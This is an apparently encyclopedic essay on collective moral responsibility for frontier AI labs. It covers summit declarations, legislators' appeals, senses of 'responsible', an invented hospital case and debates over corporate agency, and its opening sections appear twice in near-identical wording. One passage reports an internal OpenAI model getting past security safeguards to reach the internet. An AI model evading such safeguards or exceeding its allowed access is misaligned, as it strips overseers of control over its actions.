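# Collective moral responsibility for frontier AI research

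## What is claimed when AI developers are called collectively responsible

Collective moral responsibility is the responsibility that people together, or a group itself, bear for harm they have done or ought to prevent. Most philosophers use the term to mean blame for past harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), though a growing number ask instead what a group should do to remedy harm or stop it recurring. Governments, legislators, researchers and company heads now apply the idea to frontier AI research, which is work to build, train or test the most capable general AI models of the day. A few companies, usually called frontier developers or labs, do most of this work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

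In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England and issued an early official statement. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they affirmed that actors developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, took these actors to be mainly well-resourced technology companies, and also the governments of the countries that house them. The wording would equally cover individual researchers. The countries did not say to whom developers owe this responsibility, and on answering for failure they did no more than "encourage" transparency and accountability. In a separate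 statement on safety testing, also published by the UK government, summit participants called safety a "shared responsibility", in particular between those who develop a system and those who deploy it. They also gave users some responsibility for safe use, and governments responsibility for the overall framework.

By 2026 the wording was more openly moral. On 3 September five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, the lead sponsors of their states' frontier AI safety laws, issued a joint letter, posted on the New York State Assembly website. In the letter, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that the labs have the technical expertise and "the moral responsibility to take extraordinary action" on the challenges they "have set in motion". They were more definite than the governments at Bletchley,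 addressing every frontier lab and asking for one thing, a jointly negotiated and independently verifiable agreement on the pace of development. But they did not separate two grounds for responsibility. Anyone with the expertise would have a reason to help, while the second reason applies only to those who set the challenges in motion. Nor did the legislators say whether a willing lab owes anything while the others refuse, or what should happen to a lab that declines.

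Other appeals of the same year name other parties. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the field. The five state legislators turned to the labs because they expected AI to move faster than government. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to act. Dave Karpf objected to leaving the matter to Amodei, whose company was then winning the race he proposed to slow. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf framed the question as whether the industry should regulate itself. The employees, the legislators and Amodei may each have good reasons for assigning the duty to someone else, but as long as they all do so, it does not yet belong to anyone.

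### The parties and what each controls

Eight parties recur in these disputes, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Researcher | Her own labour; what she tests, reports, publishes or refuses to do |
| Manager | Staffing, deadlines, and which findings reach the people above |
| Board | The choice of chief executive; company-wide policy |
| Company | Whether and when to train a model, use it internally or release it |
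| Investor | The supply of capital, and any votes that come with shares |
| Rival company | Its own pace, and through that the pressure on everyone else |
| Academic field | Methods, publication, the training of newcomers, standards of good practice |
| State | Law, inspection, penalties and public money |

In practice, these distinctions are less clear. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges its board to balance financial interests against a public mission. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of that board, even now that the public can buy the shares (Exame, *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'*, 2026). The trust therefore holds part of the board's power. Investors matter too. Anthropic's share offering of November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The physicist Max Tegmark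 urged buyers of those shares to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", as quoted in The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

The gap between being able to judge a model's safety and having the power to decide on its release is widest for researchers. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that their employers can safely release certain unfinished models. These staff can judge that better than almost anyone outside the companies, but the companies decide whether to release the models.

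### Senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" has several meanings, even when applied to one person. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing the ways a statement of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" can be true.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. An actor has it by being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one, and having it does not by itself make the actor blameworthy. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on most of its capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Business Standard's *Is AI development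 outpacing human control?*). Whoever started that run was a cause of the breach in this sense, and so, presumably, was whoever left the weakness in the safeguards.

Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or praise for what has happened. Porter and colleagues require that the actor caused the outcome, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame, they also require that the actor fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, in November 2026, is about responsibility in this sense. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and whether the company deserves blame for that depends on its past conduct.

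Forward-looking responsibility, by contrast, is a duty to ensure that something happens or does not happen. It does not depend on who caused what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it with an obligation to perform one particular act, because it leaves the holder some freedom to choose the means. For example, Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so if the company had a duty to wait, it had that duty without having done anything wrong.

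Role responsibility comes with a position. A lab's evaluator must probe new models for dangerous abilities because that is her job, while a colleague in accounts need not. According to Porter and colleagues, assigning such a role fairly requires that the task be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer who must deliver on time and also make sure that the product is safe.

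Accountability means having to answer to someone who can demand an explanation and respond to it. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving resentment, blame or a demand for apology. An evaluator who reports to a safety manager is accountable within the lab. The lab as a whole is less consistently accountable, and Amodei's November proposals would strengthen its accountability. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he asked Congress to require outside evaluators inside AI companies and to let the government halt a model that has become too powerful to contain easily.

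Legal liability, finally, is exposure to punishment or an order to pay compensation. To prove negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that AI companies face lawsuits over loss of control. Filing such a suit alleges liability but does not establish it.

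An actor can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. It can cause harm without being blameworthy, and it can have a duty to fix harm that someone else caused. Much of the confusion in arguments about the labs arises because one side is denying blame while the other is asserting a duty.

### Four things "collective" can mean

The adjective brings its own ambiguity, which is easiest to see in an invented case.

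Suppose a developer plans six weeks of tests to find out whether its new model can help people break into computer networks. A rival is about to release a model, so the head of product asks to end the tests after ten days, and the head of safety, whose consent the company requires, agrees. The evaluator runs the tests she can in that time and writes in her report that she has not tried any attack lasting longer than an hour. The release committee's written rule is to block a release only if the report lists a dangerous finding. The report lists none, so the committee approves the release. Two months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network with the kind of long attack that nobody tested. The rival also cut its tests short, but no harm resulted.

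Someone who now calls the people involved collectively responsible may mean that each of them bears a share of the responsibility. On this view, blame is divided according to contribution. The philosophers Joel Feinberg and Larry May would divide it this way in loosely organised groups, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*. The two heads would get most of the blame, the committee members a little, and the evaluator, who recorded the gap, perhaps none. Feinberg discusses a group of people who all drive home drunk, one of whom hits somebody. The others share his fault but not his responsibility for the injury, and the rival's staff look much like those other drivers. A weakness of this view is that when hundreds of contributors are each slightly careless, it may be hard to find anyone who is responsible for much, a difficulty known as the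 problem of many hands.

A second speaker means that the company is responsible as a unit. She faults the committee's rule, which covered dangerous findings but not missing tests. Perhaps nobody now on the committee wrote it. Peter French calls an organisation of this kind a conglomerate, meaning that its identity is more than the identities of its members, and he holds that judging the organisation does not by itself settle whether any member is to blame. On this view the company has to change the rule, and it still owes the hospital something after everyone involved has left. Philosophers dispute whether a company can be a moral agent in the way this requires, but the claim differs from the claim about shares because it could be true even if every individual had a decent excuse.

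Joint responsibility is a third possibility. The heads of product and safety agreed on the short test, and neither could have brought it about alone. On this view, each is responsible, together with the other, for the whole harm. Michael Zimmerman gives the example of a group of people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. If responsibility were divided among them, each could reduce his share by inviting more people to push, which seems absurd. Zimmerman concludes that everyone who takes part is fully responsible. In the invented case, the two heads would therefore each bear more responsibility than if it were divided into shares. The evaluator would not be jointly responsible unless running the shortened test counts as joining their plan. The rival's staff made their decision separately, so they would not be jointly responsible either unless something else connects them.

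The last claim is about the field. No shared minimum existed for tests of this kind, and no single developer could set one for the rest. Researchers at both companies, with academic specialists in testing, might have set one together, but philosophers disagree about whether people in their position have a duty to organise. Virginia Held argues that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to do so. In one of her cases, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building, bleeding from the leg. They don't agree on a plan, and nobody ties a tourniquet. Held blames the group for not organising itself so that it could make a decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this judgement puzzling. It says that blame in such a loose collection falls entirely on the three individuals, and that the man needed one person with good sense to take the initiative.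 Violetta Igneski defends a view close to Held's, that people who together can prevent a harm, and who know or should know that they can, have a duty as a group to prevent it. But that capacity can hardly be enough. The duty must also be fair given the other demands on the group, and people with such a duty cannot act as a group until somebody organises them.

That last difficulty seems to me the serious one for AI research, which has conferences and journals but no procedure for making binding decisions.

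## What is claimed when AI developers are called collectively responsible

Collective moral responsibility is the responsibility that people bear together, or that a group itself bears, for harm they have done or ought to prevent. Most philosophers who use the term mean blame for past harm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), but a growing number ask what a group should do to remedy harm or stop it recurring. Governments, legislators, researchers and company heads now apply the idea to frontier AI research, which builds, trains or tests the most capable general AI models of the day. A small number of companies, usually called frontier developers or labs, do most of this work. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI.

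In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued an early official statement at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, affirms that actors developing frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility for ensuring the safety of these AI systems", through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) takes these actors to be mainly well-resourced technology companies, and also the governments of the countries that house them, though the wording would equally cover individual researchers. The declaration does not specify to whom developers owe this responsibility, and on answering for failure it only "encourages" transparency and accountability. In a separate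 statement on safety testing, also published by the UK government, summit participants called safety a "shared responsibility", in particular between those who develop a system and those who deploy it. They also assigned users some responsibility for safe use and governments responsibility for the overall framework.

The wording of 2026 is more openly moral. On 3 September, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California, the lead sponsors of their states' frontier AI safety laws, issued a joint letter. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that the labs have the technical expertise and "the moral responsibility to take extraordinary action" on the challenges they "have set in motion". They were more definite than the governments at Bletchley. They addressed every frontier lab and asked for one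 thing, a jointly negotiated and independently verifiable agreement on the pace of development. But their sentence gives two grounds for responsibility without distinguishing them. Expertise would give anyone who had it a reason to help, while the second ground applies only to those who set the challenges in motion. The legislators also did not say whether a willing lab owes anything while the others refuse, or what should happen to a lab that declines.

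Other appeals of the same year address other parties. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing the field. The five state legislators turned to the labs because they expected AI to move faster than government. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to letting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set the pace, since his company was then winning the race he proposed to slow. In November, Amodei set out principles for national legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The employees, the legislators and Amodei may all be right that the party they address should act, but whether it can do what they ask depends on what it controls.

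### The parties and what each controls

Eight parties recur in these disputes, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Researcher | Her own labour; what she tests, reports, publishes or refuses to do |
| Manager | Staffing, deadlines, and which findings reach the people above |
| Board | The choice of chief executive; company-wide policy |
| Company | Whether and when to train a model, use it internally or release it |
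| Investor | The supply of capital, and any votes that come with shares |
| Rival company | Its own pace, and through that the pressure on everyone else |
| Academic field | Methods, publication, the training of newcomers, standards of good practice |
| State | Law, inspection, penalties and public money |

These distinctions are less clear in practice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board is legally obliged to balance financial interests against a public mission. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of that board even now that the public can buy shares (Exame, *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'*, 2026). The trust therefore shares the board's power. Investors matter too. Anthropic's share offering of November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The physicist Max Tegmark urged buyers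 of those shares to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

Researchers have the widest gap between their ability to judge a model's safety and their power to decide on its release. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly doubt that their employers can safely release certain models still under development, according to Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*. They can judge this better than almost anyone outside the companies, but the companies decide whether to release the models.

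### Senses of "responsible"

Even when applied to one person, "responsible" has several meanings. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing the ways in which a statement of the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O" can be true.

Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. An actor has it by being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model got past security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).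 Whoever set that model running was a cause of the breach in this sense. Whoever left the weakness in the safeguards presumably was too, but this alone does not show that either is to blame.

Backward-looking responsibility is being open to blame or praise for what has happened. Porter and colleagues require that the actor caused the outcome, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. For blame, they also require that the actor fell short of a duty or an expected standard of care. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, led an appeal called *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which uses this sense of responsibility. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and whether the company deserves that blame depends on its past conduct.

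Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen. It does not depend on who caused what, and it leaves the holder some freedom in choosing the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts it in this respect with an obligation to perform one particular act. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay the first training stage of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and what people intend). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so if the company had a duty to wait, it had that duty without having done anything wrong.

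Role responsibility comes with a position. A lab's evaluator must test a new model for dangerous abilities because that is her job, while an accountant at the same lab doesn't have to. Porter and colleagues argue that a task assigned to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer who must both deliver on time and ensure that the product is safe.

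Accountability means having to answer to someone who can demand an explanation and respond to it. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" differently, to mean deserving resentment, blame or a demand for apology.) An evaluator who reports to a safety manager is accountable within the lab. The lab as a whole is less consistently accountable, and Amodei's November proposals would strengthen its accountability. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he wants the law to place outside evaluators inside AI companies and to let the government halt a model that has become too powerful to contain easily.

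Finally, legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. To establish negligence in common-law countries, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that AI companies face lawsuits over loss of control, though filing a lawsuit only alleges liability.

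An actor can cause harm without being blameworthy, and can have a duty to repair harm that someone else caused. So a lab that denies blame, even justifiably, has not answered a critic who says it has a duty.

### Four things "collective" can mean

The adjective brings its own ambiguity, which is easiest to see in an invented case.

Suppose a developer plans six weeks of tests to find out whether its new model can help people break into computer networks. A rival is about to release, so the head of product asks to end the tests after ten days, and the head of safety, whose consent the company requires, agrees. The evaluator runs the tests she can in that time and writes in her report that she has not tried any attack lasting longer than an hour. Under its written rule, the release committee checks only whether the report lists a dangerous finding. It finds none and approves the release. Two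 months later, criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's network with the kind of long attack that nobody tried. The rival also cut its tests short, but no harm resulted.

Someone who calls the people involved collectively responsible may mean that each of them bears a share of the blame, depending on what they contributed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the philosophers Joel Feinberg and Larry May would divide blame this way in loosely organised groups. The two heads bear most of it, the committee members a little, and the evaluator, who recorded the gap, perhaps none. Feinberg discusses a group of people who all drive home drunk, one of whom hits somebody. The others share his fault but not his guilt for the injury, and the rival's staff look much like the drivers who hit no one. A weakness of this view is that when there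 are hundreds of contributors, each slightly careless, it may be hard to find anyone who answers for much. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

Another speaker means that the company is responsible as a unit. She finds the fault in the committee's rule, which covered dangerous findings but not missing tests, and which perhaps nobody now on the committee wrote. Peter French calls such an organisation a conglomerate, meaning that its identity amounts to more than the identities of its members. He holds that deciding whether the organisation is to blame does not by itself settle whether any member is. On this view, the company has to change the rule, and it still owes the hospital something after everyone involved has left. Philosophers dispute whether a company can be a moral agent in the way this requires, but the claim differs from the claim about shares because it could be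 true even if every individual had a decent excuse.

The speaker may instead mean joint responsibility. In the invented case, the heads of product and safety agreed on the short test, and neither could have brought it about alone. On this reading, each is responsible, together with the other, for the whole harm. Michael Zimmerman gives the example of a group of people who push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, and he holds every willing participant fully responsible. If responsibility were divided into shares, each pusher could reduce his own by inviting more people to push, which seems absurd. The two heads therefore each bear more responsibility than they would if it were divided between them. The evaluator does not share in this joint responsibility unless running the shortened test counts as joining their plan. The rival's staff, who made their decision separately, are also excluded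 unless something more connects them to the two heads.

Another claim is that the field as a whole had a duty to organise. In the story, no shared minimum existed for tests of this kind, and no single developer could set one for the rest. Researchers at both companies and academic specialists in testing might have set one together. Virginia Held argues that even a chance collection of people can be responsible for failing to organise. In one of her cases, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building, bleeding from the leg. They don't agree on a plan, and nobody ties a tourniquet. Held blames the group for not turning itself into one that could decide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article calls this judgement puzzling, because blame in so loose a collection falls entirely on the three individuals, and the man needed one person with the sense to take the initiative.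 Violetta Igneski defends a view close to Held's. She argues that people who together have the capacity to prevent a harm, and who know it or should know it, have a duty as a group to prevent it.

Capacity can hardly be enough, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article adds that the duty must be fair given the other demands on the group, and that people without any organisation cannot yet act as a group. This lack of organisation is a serious obstacle in AI research, which has conferences and journals but no procedure for making decisions that bind its members. In practice, a duty of the field may therefore amount to a duty of individuals to take steps towards forming a body that can act. That would be an odd answer to give the hospital, because such a duty would have existed even if the criminals had never attacked, and it does not establish who should pay.

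Actual appeals differ in the same ways. The MisAnthropic signatories blame one company as a unit. The five state legislators also address each lab as a unit, but they ask for something only the labs together could supply, so their letter also presupposes that a group that has not yet organised itself has a duty. The Bletchley sentence fits all four meanings, which may partly explain why so many governments could agree to it.

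### The questions at issue, and two tests

At Bletchley the governments named deliberate misuse and loss of human control as the main sources of danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed both, with cyberattacks and bioterrorism as the forms of misuse, and added serious economic disruption. He argued that a commercial race makes these risks more acute, and the speed of development has become an ethical question in its own right. Another question, which neither the Bletchley governments nor the five legislators raised, is whether AI systems might have moral status, meaning interests that people ought to respect for the system's own sake. Which group can plausibly be held responsible depends on the question being asked. In misuse, somebody outside the lab commits the wrong, and the issue is how far the developer contributed to it. With loss of control, there may be no other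 wrongdoer. No single company sets the speed of the whole field, so a complaint about speed usually concerns several companies or the state.

One test of any claim of collective responsibility is whether it is true of the group it names, in the senses of "responsible" and "collective" that the speaker intends. The MisAnthropic organisers, for instance, write that Anthropic "and its rivals" are racing to build AI that improves itself. If that is a fault, several companies are at fault, and only the charge that Anthropic trades on a reputation for safety is specific to Anthropic.

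The other test is whether the claim gives others something to hold someone to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being responsible, which is a fact about the actor, from holding an actor responsible, which other people do within a social or legal practice. A claim can pass either test and fail the other. Courts sometimes make an employer pay for an employee's wrong whether or not the employer was at fault. Conversely, a lab may have a genuine duty to keep a voluntary commitment that nobody outside it can enforce. In a September 2026 letter to the leaders of the US Senate, posted on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups said that the labs' voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

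## Whether a company can be responsible as a company

The MisAnthropic signatories and the five state legislators both treat a company as something that can be at fault. People don't ordinarily blame storms or hammers for the damage they do, so anyone who blames a company should be able to explain what it has that a storm lacks, and why the blame shouldn't go to the people who work there instead. Some philosophers think they can explain both. They defend corporate responsibility, meaning responsibility that an organisation itself bears, beyond that of its members.

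### How an organisation could be an agent

In an influential 1979 defence of corporate moral responsibility, Peter French argued that a company can act in its own right because it has an internal decision structure, meaning a hierarchy of posts and the rules by which the people in them decide on the company's behalf. These rules let us distinguish the company's decisions from its employees' opinions. In the invented hospital case, the head of product might tell a journalist that the model is ready, but that would only be her view. When the release committee approves the model under its written rule, the company has released it, even if every member has private doubts.

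French also appealed to ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his claim that certain predicates, such as "disbanded" and "passed an amendment", can be true only of collectives. He is right about that, but it doesn't show that collectives have intentions. A traffic jam can stretch for two miles although no car does, and that doesn't give the traffic jam intentions. His argument therefore has to rest on the company's decision structure.

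Christian List and Philip Pettit later developed a more general theory of group agents, organisations that form judgements and act on them as a unit. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its representation. List accepts that even a thermostat meets this definition. A frontier developer meets it too, since it has findings about its models, plans for its products, and the means to act on both.

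A sceptic will say that all this is a manner of speaking. Anthony Quinton thought that calling the working class determined to resist a law just means that most workers are determined to resist it. List agrees that a social class may be too loosely organised to be an agent, but he thinks companies and states are different, because social scientists cannot explain the behaviour of companies and states without treating them as agents. Economists, for example, explain a firm's conduct by its beliefs about the market and its pursuit of profit. List argues that if scientists cannot do without ascribing a property to something, they have at least provisional grounds for thinking it really has that property. The argument is weakest in its claim that scientists cannot do without these ascriptions. An economist may write about the firm's beliefs only because tracing the beliefs of ten thousand employees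 would take too long, and in that case the ascription is merely convenient.

Agency is not enough for responsibility, as the thermostat example shows. Pettit (2007) sets three further conditions. The agent must face a significant choice, one between better and worse or right and wrong. It must have the understanding and evidence to judge its options, and the control to choose in accordance with its judgement. Pettit (2009) adds that, to be fit to be held responsible, an agent must be able not only to take either option but also to recognise the considerations that bear on the choice and respond as they require.

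1. An agent that faces a significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes is fit to be held responsible for what it does.
2. A suitably organised company is an agent and faces such choices.
3. Such a company can have procedures for judging its options morally, and access to the information that these judgements need.
4. Such a company can act on its judgements, and could have acted otherwise.
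5. So such a company can be fit to be held responsible.
6. What a company does is sometimes not something for which its members, taken one by one, bear blame in proportion to the harm.
7. So a company's responsibility does not always reduce to that of its members.

List supports the third premise by arguing that a company can be designed with a procedure for checking whether a course of action is permissible and stopping it if it is not. Some companies have no such procedure. For the fourth premise, he requires that the company had real alternatives and that its own decision made the difference. An executive board that considers a safer plan and rejects it seems to meet both requirements, though List admits that he cannot fully address the question of free choice in a short chapter.

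A narrower doubt about the second premise is that the argument may show that a board of ten people is an agent without showing anything about the company of several thousand, most of whom take no part in the board's decisions. French's rules offer a partial answer. Employees carry out the board's decision because they recognise it as the company's, and if they stopped, the board would have no means of acting.

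### A release board that goes against most of its members

The sixth premise needs the most support, and its defenders usually rely on a voting paradox. Suppose a lab has a three-member release board, whose rules allow a model to be released only if the safety tests were valid and the safeguards are adequate.

| Member | Tests valid? | Safeguards adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
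| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition wins by two votes to one, but two of the three members oppose release. If the board votes on the conditions and lets the conclusion follow from them, it releases the model. If it votes directly on release, it withholds the model, but its own recorded findings that the tests were valid and the safeguards adequate do not explain the refusal. A board that has to give reasons to others therefore has some motive to vote on the conditions.

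In the original version, which List uses, three judges decide whether a defendant broke a contract, and the verdict depends on three questions. The court can find the defendant liable even though all three judges think he is not. The release board can also contradict all its members if we add a third condition, that the company can withdraw the model quickly if something goes wrong. Suppose B and C think it can, and A thinks it cannot. A majority then thinks each condition is met, so the board releases the model even though every member opposes release.

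List draws on the general result that a group deciding democratically on several logically connected questions cannot always follow the majority on every question and remain consistent. Sometimes it has to adopt a view that most of its members reject. Talk of a company's own judgement therefore has a firmer basis than the economist's convenience, since asking each member whether to release a model could not establish that judgement.

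Suppose the model does serious harm. B and C can both say they opposed the release, B because she voted that the safeguards were inadequate and C because he voted that the tests were. In the version with two conditions, A favoured the release, but he may have studied the evidence carefully and made a reasonable mistake, and his vote alone could not have released the model. If each member has a fair excuse, their combined blame is less than the harm seems to call for. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, void or shortfall, and List and Pettit think a responsible company can sometimes fill it.

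*Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024) objects that the argument from voting neglects members' ability to vote strategically, which lets them control the attitudes the group forms. On the release board, B and C both opposed release, and each could have prevented it this way. If B had voted, contrary to her belief, that the tests were invalid, that condition would have failed by two votes to one and the model would have stayed in the lab. C could have done the same in the vote on the safeguards.

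The objection is less convincing as a judgement on what B ought to have done. The board asked for her honest opinion of the tests, and a safety board whose members misreport evidence to get the result they want will soon be worthless. She would also have needed to know how the others were going to vote. Her control shrinks further on a larger board. If a board of nine has three people of each opinion, every condition passes by six votes to three, and changing one vote would not change any result. Two of the people who share B's opinion would have to change their votes together. They could still do that, so they have some control, but they share it and need to organise to use it.

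B also had an honest way to challenge the result. After the count, she and C could have pointed out that most of the board opposed release and asked for the decision to be reconsidered. If the rules allowed that and neither of them spoke, they have a much weaker excuse. Whoever chose majority voting for the lab could also have chosen a different rule. If release required all three members to accept every condition, the board would never release a model against a member's judgement, though one mistaken member could block every release.

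### Whether the missing blame is really missing

The best-known real example of a shortfall is the sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that went down in 1987 after leaving Zeebrugge for Dover, killing nearly 200 people. According to List, an official inquiry found sloppiness throughout Townsend Thoresen, the company that ran the ferry, but the law held no individual responsible to an extent that seemed to match the deaths. This may seem to show that the company itself was morally responsible, since otherwise nobody was.

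List accepts corporate responsibility but rejects this argument for it. He thinks there may be harms for which no one is fully to blame. His example is a stampede in a town centre, caused when crowds meet in a way no one could have foreseen. People are hurt even though the pedestrians, the police and the local government all behaved properly, and looking for a culprit would be as pointless as after an earthquake. A shortfall in responsibility shows at most that part of one's theory of responsibility may need to change. List credits Hein Duijf with setting out the options, which are to deny the shortfall, expect more of individuals, or accept that some groups can be responsible.

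Some philosophers think it is enough to expect more of individuals, who on this view owe more care when they act within an organisation than when they act alone, because the organisation multiplies the effect of their mistakes and leaves each of them with incomplete information. Somebody who installs a chatbot on her own computer can ignore a fault that appears once in ten million conversations, but somebody who approves the same chatbot for a hundred million users cannot. Those with enough knowledge and authority to change the organisation's rules must also look after its procedures, somewhat as parents look after the conduct of a child who cannot yet judge for herself. In the case of the release board, that duty falls on whoever adopted the voting rule without asking how it would work when opponents of a release disagreed about their reasons, and on whoever kept the rule after learning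 of the problem.

This works fairly well for the ferry case. It is hard to see how a company could be sloppy at every level unless many people in it were careless, including managers whose job was to notice. The law could not hold any one of them liable, but that is poor evidence that none was morally at fault.

Blaming whoever wrote the voting rule doesn't remove every shortfall in responsibility, however. That person may have followed the best practice of the time, and each successor may have had decent grounds for leaving the rule alone. List argues that nothing guarantees that the individual shares of responsibility will add up to the whole. An individualist can accept this and say that in such a case nobody is to blame, while still making the company pay, since compensation does not require moral guilt. But the individualist can then no longer complain that the organisation itself was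 badly run, as distinct from the people who ran it. That complaint is useful when the staff have changed and the rule has not. Still, the paradox shows only that such cases are possible, and after most accidents a search for careless individuals will probably find some.

### Whether only persons can be blamed

Other critics reject corporate responsibility whether or not there is a shortfall, because they think a company is the wrong kind of thing to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several versions of this view. H.D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948 because he thought people were guilty only for conduct they themselves considered wrong. R.S. Downie held that moral fault requires a faulty moral decision, which only an individual can make. Matthew Baddorf argues that something without consciousness has no mind and is therefore not a fit object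 of blame.

Miller and Feltes (2021), in *Collective responsibility and counter-terrorism*, likewise hold that only individual persons can be morally responsible. By a group's responsibility, they mean the joint responsibility of the people in it who pursue a common end. The release board is an awkward case for them because B and C did not have release as an end. They describe a jury as jointly reaching its verdict, and they could perhaps say something similar about the board, whose members shared the end of settling the matter by their agreed procedure. B and C would then be jointly responsible for deciding by that procedure, but it is much less clear that they would also be responsible for releasing a model they thought unsafe.

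List answers the argument from consciousness by separating responsibility from moral status. He agrees that companies almost certainly have no experiences, and concludes that they do not matter for their own sake and have only the rights that serve people's interests. But his conditions for responsibility concern judgement, information and control, and a company can satisfy these without feeling anything. List treats these conditions as sufficient for the purposes of his chapter. Baddorf would deny that they are sufficient. The disagreement is about what blame is for. There is no point in blaming a company if the aim is to make it feel guilty. But if blame is a demand to admit a fault, make it good and change, a company can do these things through its officers, often with more money than an individual has.

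A related objection, about control, is that founders and managers give a company its goals and beliefs, so these seem not to be the company's own, and it would be unfair to blame the company for acting on them. List compares a company with a human body. A person's actions depend on her muscles and brain, but she performs them, not her visual cortex. List acknowledges that employees, unlike muscles, are agents, but replies that even if some part of the brain were an agent, the person's actions would still be hers. This seems right as far as it goes, and it allows the company to be an agent without excusing the people in it.

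Blaming a company does not excuse the individuals involved, though many people worry that it will. An executive who says "the company failed" has named no one, and every colleague can suppose that putting things right is somebody else's job. List answers that individuals remain responsible for what they knowingly and voluntarily do in three kinds of role. Managers and representatives enact the company's decisions, directors, owners and even regulators authorise them, and founders or policymakers design the organisation that produces them.

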